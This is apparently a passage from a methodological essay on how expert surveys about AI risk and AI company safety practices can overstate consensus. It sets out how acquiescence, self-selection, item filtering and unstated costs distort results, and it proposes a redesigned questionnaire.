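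Before the second and third rounds, panellists received histograms of the group's ratings, along with the anonymous comments and an AI-generated summary above them. They could then revise their ratings. Histograms improve on the medians that worried Sackman because a panellist who disagrees with the majority can see whether others gave ratings similar to hers.

The questionnaire was long. On average, panellists claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks. For each of these, they rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors and 7 kinds of actor, and the responsibility of the same 7 kinds of actor. That made 28 ratings per risk, or about 236 per person, plus 17 probability distributions. The researchers therefore filled in each panellist's previous answers in the later rounds. This probably protects against conformity, because keeping an answer takes no effort. But it also means an unchanged rating may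 reflect either conviction or just a wish to finish.

The main text doesn't report how much the ratings changed between rounds, which would be the most useful result for judging whether panellists conformed. Saeri and colleagues have made the study's data public, so other researchers could look for these changes there and check whether ratings moved towards the median on every risk or mainly on those where somebody had made a good argument.

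Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The 58 who didn't could have affected the results in the way described above, depending on how the researchers treated their answers. The sample sizes for individual risks range from 34 to 163, which match the numbers of the original 272 panellists who claimed expertise in the smallest and largest categories. The researchers may therefore have kept the ratings of people who left early, which would limit the effect.

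Under the rule in the study's main text, panellists reached consensus on a rating of vulnerability or responsibility if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. The supplement puts the second figure at 50%, and the captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the first condition. If 93% of panellists were within a point of the median and 55% chose it, they would have reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the main text.

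Panellists agreed far more about extremes. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference may be arithmetic, because a median at the top of the scale requires about half the panel to have chosen the top rating, which almost satisfies the second part of the consensus rule. A median of 3 can occur even if few people chose 3.

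### The case for anonymity and written reasons

Saeri and colleagues argue that the Delphi method reduces conformity and the influence of status, because panellists read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them. A junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without realising it. They also think that repeated rounds remove disagreement that arises only because people understood a definition differently, while leaving real disagreement in place.

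In some of the published comments, panellists disagreed with their colleagues. One complained that other experts overlooked the part that users play in producing toxic content. Another dismissed his colleagues' explanation of biased AI systems as "a mere hand-waving argument". These panellists had read the feedback and felt free to reject it. The researchers selected a few comments for each risk, partly because they were distinctive, so we can't tell how common such resistance was.

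The written reasons also revealed that the question on one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient, had failed. Some panellists were assigning responsibility for harm done to AI systems and others for harm done to humans, and the severity scale had no category for harm to AI. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that experts found the risk unimportant. Without the comments, the scores would have looked like clear evidence that they did.

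The panellists also disagreed when each had to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, and no other risk reached 25%. (The percentages fit 213 answers, about the number of people who finished all rounds.) If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%, so the panellists did share some priorities. But nearly three quarters of them left out the group's top concern even after three rounds of feedback, so any pressure to conform didn't produce agreement on which risks matter most.

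Anonymity, written reasons, full histograms and limited choices all offer some protection against inflated agreement, but they don't address who joined the panel or what was on the list. The researchers fixed the 24 categories in advance, though panellists could criticise them in comments, and one asked for another type of affected person. Feedback also tells panellists what the majority thinks, so anonymity removes the pressure to agree with prominent individuals but not the pressure to agree with the majority.

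Many panellists later gave up some of their anonymity by becoming co-authors of the paper, which has 188 authors, including a core research team of five. The offer of co-authorship may have encouraged people to finish, but it didn't reward any particular rating, because Saeri and colleagues report individual answers only in aggregate or without names. It may have appealed less to experts who didn't want their names on a warning about AI, though some panellists took part without becoming authors. The paper ends by calling for "urgent, concrete action", but many of its authors had supplied the ratings behind that call, so the 188 signatures don't show that much support from outside the panel.

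The Delphi study did not cover which measures would work, what they would cost or which ones anyone should adopt. Of the limitations it lists, this is the difference that matters most for the 2023 results. It suggests that a separate Delphi could assess possible measures for effectiveness and tractability, and cites the 2023 survey at that point. Such a study could improve on the 2023 survey by letting experts explain their ratings and respond to objections. If it reused the same 50 practices, though, panellists could spend three rounds discussing a list when most of them had agreed with almost everything on it in the first round.

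## How the effects combine and how a survey could separate them

How much each effect matters depends on the conclusion a reader wants to draw. More survey rounds would not fix a one-sided list of practices, but someone who only wants to know whether experts favour outside audits can ignore that flaw. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which examines the use of surveys in AI research and governance, treats acquiescence, framing and unrepresentative samples as separate problems. The table compares five effects with three claims readers might take from the 2023 results.

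| Effect | "Experts support this practice" | "They support this one more than that one" | "They agree on the whole agenda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Too high, usually by a few points | Order mostly intact, gaps smaller | Too high by a few points |
| Self-selection | Too high if supporters answer more often | Intact unless it favours one of the two practices | Too high |
| Authorship and filtering | Unaffected by filtering, but vague wording can raise it | Mostly intact for practices on the list | Much too high |
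| No rejected options | Little affected | Little affected | Hardly tested |
| No costs | Holds only in principle | Can reverse if the costs differ | Experts may not want to pay for everything |

Filtering the list of practices does not affect the 98% support for audits, but it can change the survey's average of 85.2%. With the same expert opinions, replacing ten typical practices with ten that had 30% support would have lowered the average to 74%.

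Even an unbiased average would not show how many experts support every practice. If each of 50 practices had 85% support and experts' views on them were unrelated, only about 0.03% of experts would support all 50. Experts who support one safeguard tend to support others, so the real share is probably much higher. Schuett and colleagues published their data, so researchers could count the respondents who never disagreed with a practice.

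Acquiescence mostly preserves the order of the practices. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything and a share *s* of the others support a practice, measured support is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. With *a* at 5%, practices that 90% and 50% of the others support would score 90.5% and 52.5%.

Acquiescence can hide differences between practices near the top of the scale. Suppose it raises every rating by one step, up to the maximum of 2. A practice that everyone would otherwise rate 1 and a practice that half would rate 1 and half would rate 2 would both get 2 from everyone, so the two practices would appear tied. Acquiescence can also change the order of practices lower on the scale if people acquiesce more on unfamiliar practices than on familiar ones.

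Self-selection can also change how practices rank. If open-source developers ignore the invitation, measured support for restricting open releases will rise more than support for chief risk officers.

Questions that leave out a practice's drawbacks are harder to correct for, because the omission changes what every rating means. In 2023, 98% of respondents supported audits and 73% supported notifying a government before deployment. If a third of the audits' supporters would stop supporting them if they caused a two-month delay, support would fall to 65%. Notifying a government takes almost no time, so it would keep its support and become the more popular of the two.

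### How 55% could become 85%

Suppose that 55% of the field would support the average proposal in the item pool at its realistic cost. Four steps, all with invented numbers, can turn this modest majority into the level of agreement that the 2023 survey reported:

1. Support varies across proposals along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers list only proposals from the more popular half. Average support on the list is 55 + 0.80 × 15, or 67%.
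2. The statements mention no costs, so one in five of the people who would reject a practice at its real cost agree with it. Support rises to 74%.
3. Supporters are twice as likely as everyone else to receive an invitation and answer it. The ratio of supporters to others doubles from 2.8 to 5.6, which takes support to 85%.
4. Of the respondents, 5% would agree with anything. Most of them support the average practice already, so support only rises to 85.5%.

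The next table leaves out each step in turn, then puts it back with a stronger assumption.

| Effect | Result without it | Stronger assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 79% | The researchers list only the most popular quarter | 89% |
| Missing costs | 81% | Two in five opponents agree when they see no cost | 90% |
| Self-selection | 75% | Supporters are four times as likely to take part | 92% |
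| Acquiescence | 85% | 14% of respondents would agree with anything | 87% |

Self-selection has the largest effect in this example and acquiescence the smallest. Acquiescence can only add agreement from people who don't already support a practice, and few of them are left by the last step. It would matter more on a list with unpopular items. Acquiescence is also easier to measure than self-selection, because researchers can randomise the wording of a question but not who is willing to answer it.

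We can also run the steps backwards to estimate what the field thinks of a single practice, in which case filtering no longer matters. With the other three assumptions unchanged, 98% agreement in the survey corresponds to 95% in the field, 85% to 66%, and 42% to only 5%. The last figure is surely too low, because the calculation again counts neutral and unsure respondents as opponents. Practices with near-unanimous agreement still have strong support after we correct for all three effects, but those with lukewarm agreement may have much less support than the survey shows.

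Even allowing for chance in who answered, the example would produce only one or two practices with 98% support, whereas the survey had seven. Experts could be lukewarm about most proposals and still almost all want seven of them, but support would then have to vary more between proposals than the example assumes. Under milder assumptions, more of the measured consensus would be real. If supporters were only 1.2 times as likely to take part, 5% of respondents acquiesced and costs made no difference, average support of 85% in the survey would mean about 82% in the field.

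### A different questionnaire

The 2023 data cannot settle which of these assumptions is closest to the truth, but a new survey could test most of them. One version could look like this:

| Part | Questions per person | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about which practices matter most | 1 | 2 |
| Practices from a public catalogue, about half with reversed wording | 23 | 8 |
| Statements written by critics, about half with reversed wording | 7 | 2 |
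| Rival answers to the same question | 4 | 2 |
| Practices with a stated cost | 6 | 3 |

The timings are guesses and allow about 20 seconds for each of the 30 agree-disagree statements. The total of 17 minutes is six more than the 2023 median. Busy experts may be less willing to answer a longer survey, though existing surveys don't suggest that response rates would collapse. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a survey of machine learning researchers took a median of 17.4 minutes, and 17% of those contacted completed at least part of it. The earlier survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* took 12 minutes and had a response rate of 21%. The surveys also differed in year and content, so length may not explain the gap in response rates.

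### Where the items come from

Drawing the items from an existing catalogue would remove much of the survey researchers' choice over what to include. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 subcategories, such as whistleblower protection, staged deployment and incident reporting. The survey researchers could draw two measures at random from each subcategory, 46 in all, and show each expert one measure from each pair.

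Drawing from the whole catalogue at random would be simpler, but it would overrepresent a few sources and topics. About 45% of the entries come from two documents, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by the British government. Two subcategories, "testing and auditing" and "risk management", contain 30% of the entries.

The catalogue has its own selection effects. It includes only actions that some document proposed and that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The 2023 survey itself supplied 51 entries, and the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues supplied 28. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier report on the same catalogue by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, adds that the documents rarely mention ways of aligning models with human values and focus on companies that build the most advanced systems. Drawing items at random would therefore stop researchers from choosing the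 ones they prefer, but most items would still be proposals that somebody favoured.

Some entries would also be unclear. One recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which many AI researchers won't recognize as a method of finding hazards in complex systems. Even "red teaming" refers to different activities in different documents. The researchers would have to rewrite the entries in plain language, which brings back some of their discretion, but they could publish the original wording next to the new one. They could also test the entries by asking a few experts to think aloud as they answer. In the 2025 Delphi, Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale this way on six experts and changed some of its thresholds.

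Critics of the safety agenda could write the items the catalogue lacks. An open-source developer might propose that companies should release model weights unless a regulator can identify a specific danger, and an economist might propose that companies should not need government permission to train a model. Many safety specialists would presumably reject both, and it would be interesting if they didn't.

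Sceptics also need answers that they can honestly choose. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and included the option that no method ever will, which 17.8% of respondents picked. Without that option, the survey would have missed their objection or lost them as respondents. Its organisers, Müller and Bostrom, also avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have linked the questionnaire to one camp. A new survey could likewise write "companies developing the most capable AI models" instead of "AGI labs".

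None of the AI surveys discussed so far gave critics this role. Critics might write slogans that nobody outside their camp could accept, and respondents might then reject the wording rather than the idea. To prevent this, supporters and critics could agree on the wording of every statement before the survey opens. This would be a form of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi can't resolve. Negotiating the wording would take weeks, and each extra statement would leave less time for the others.

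### Asking before showing

In the 2023 survey, respondents could propose practices only at the end, after they had seen the researchers' list. A new survey could begin with an empty text box and ask for up to three practices that AI companies should adopt. If 40 of 51 experts wrote "outside audits" before seeing any list, acquiescence could not explain their agreement. Omissions would be harder to interpret, since an expert may leave out risk assessments because she takes them for granted.

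Open answers create a lot of work. Uuk and colleagues invited their 76 respondents to explain their ratings and propose further measures, and received around 120 pages of text. Limiting each respondent to three short proposals would keep the work manageable.

An open question could also influence the ratings that follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some researchers when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when it could do every occupation. In the aggregate forecasts, the chance reached 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events seem nearly the same. Only the occupations group had first considered several specific jobs and named one that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest that thinking through examples may have contributed.

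A new survey could test for such an effect by asking half the respondents the open question before they see the list and the other half after. Only the first half's proposals would be free of the list's influence, so the survey would collect half as many of these as if it asked everyone the open question first.

### Randomising the wording

Each of the 30 agree-disagree statements would have two versions, one supporting the practice and one rejecting it, and each respondent would see one of them at random. One expert might see "Companies should commission an outside audit before releasing a powerful model", and another might see "Companies can release a powerful model without an outside audit".

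AI experts have answered randomised surveys before, and wording can change their answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in what year human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely it would be by a given year. The estimated time until a 50% chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second. Small changes may make no difference, though. When the same researchers added one example to their definition of AI safety research, respondents gave that research almost the same priority as before. Neither experiment reversed a claim, so neither measured acquiescence.

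A field as small as AI safety can't provide enough people to measure acquiescence on a single practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *d* between two wordings at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

respondents, where *p* is the level of support. The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. For a 5-point gap near 85% agreement,

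*n* = 7.84 × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 800

That is 800 people per version, or 1,600 in total. At a 15% response rate, the researchers would need to send nearly 10,700 invitations. With 51 respondents split between two versions, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points or more. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people, enough to detect a 4-point gap on one item, but most of their respondents were not specialists in safety practices.

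Pooling all the items makes the task feasible. If researchers randomised the wording of 50 items among 51 people, they would have 2,550 ratings, or 1,275 per wording. The standard error of the average gap would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/1,275 + 1/1,275)) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. A 5-point gap would be more than three standard errors from zero.

This calculation treats the ratings as independent, but some people acquiesce more than others. If the gap varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation would contribute a standard error of 10/√51, or 1.4 points. The two sources together would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

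The shorter questionnaire, with 30 agree-disagree statements, would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it would detect a real 5-point gap only about six times in ten. If all 92 people invited in 2023 answered, it would detect the gap more than eight times in ten, so persuading more invitees to answer would make acquiescence easier to detect as well as reduce nonresponse.

Estimates for individual practices would be less precise, because each expert would see only one of every pair from the catalogue. About 25 people would rate each practice, half of them in each wording. The standard error for a practice with 85% support would be about 7 points, compared with 5 if all 51 had rated it. Grace and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off to keep their survey brief. Each person estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks, but there were so many respondents that each task still received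 around 250 estimates.

People can also misread reversed statements. If 85% of respondents support a practice and one in ten misreads the reversed statement, the misreading would produce a false gap of 7 points, which is larger than the effect the researchers want to measure. The statement about releasing a model "without an outside audit" avoids the word "not", which should help, but it isn't an exact opposite of the original. The researchers would have to choose between wording that is easy to read and wording that is logically exact, and could test both in a pilot.

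### Adding rivals and costs

For the rival questions, respondents could choose who should have the final decision on releasing a dangerous model, with answers such as the company's board, a government regulator, an independent panel, or nobody other than the courts. The 2024 survey on thresholds had respondents rate such alternatives separately and found clear opposition to several. Choosing one answer takes less time than rating four, but the survey would no longer show whether an expert would find her second choice acceptable.

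The items that state a trade-off would also have randomised versions. A third of respondents would see a statement about audits that mentions no delay, a third would see the same audits with a one-month delay to every release, and a third would see them with a three-month delay. With six such practices and 51 respondents, each version would receive about 102 ratings. If average support fell from 85% with no delay mentioned to 65% with a three-month delay, the drop would be more than three standard errors. A drop to 75% would be less than two, so the researchers could not be confident it was real.

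Experts may not know what to make of a precise cost. For this reason, and because numbers might anchor people's answers, Saeri and colleagues decided not to quantify the effort in their scenario of pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks, for example as a percentage of GDP. They concede that panellists may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

A delay in months is easier to picture than a share of GDP, but the survey's designers still have to justify the number. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* also warns that a questionnaire can lead respondents to see a simple trade-off between benefits and risks. A three-month delay would discourage an expert who wants audits but thinks good auditors could finish in two weeks from agreeing. A comment box next to these six items would let her object, though it would add a minute or two to the survey.

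### Going back to the people who did not answer

Even with a perfect questionnaire, the researchers wouldn't know the views of the 41 people who didn't answer in 2023. To find out more, they could pick 20 of these people at random and ask each two short questions, one about audits and one about pausing.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 reply and nine of them support a pause. If the five who refused again think like the 15 who replied, we can apply this 60% to all 41 and add the 47 original supporters. Estimated support among everyone invited is then 78%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Without any follow-up, we would know only that support was between 51% and 96%.

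Getting 15 replies would be hard. At the response rate Müller and Bostrom got with personal emails, about two of the new survey's 20 people would reply. Müller and Bostrom had already asked people in their original letter to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. A phone call or a request from a trusted colleague might work better, but persistent reminders can annoy people enough that they refuse the next survey.

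Who sends the invitation may also affect who responds. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the response rate was 65% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 29% among the most cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom think some of these differences arose because the conference participants knew them as organisers or hosts. Sceptics might be more willing to take part if one of the critics who helped write the statements also signed the invitation.

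To follow up, researchers also need a record of who has answered. Müller and Bostrom sent most people a unique link, but they had to reach the Greek association through its mailing list and couldn't tell which members had replied. Schuett and colleagues collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires to keep the answers anonymous. Researchers could use the same method to see whom to remind without revealing what anyone thought, although an expert with an unpopular opinion would have to trust them to keep the two questionnaires separate.
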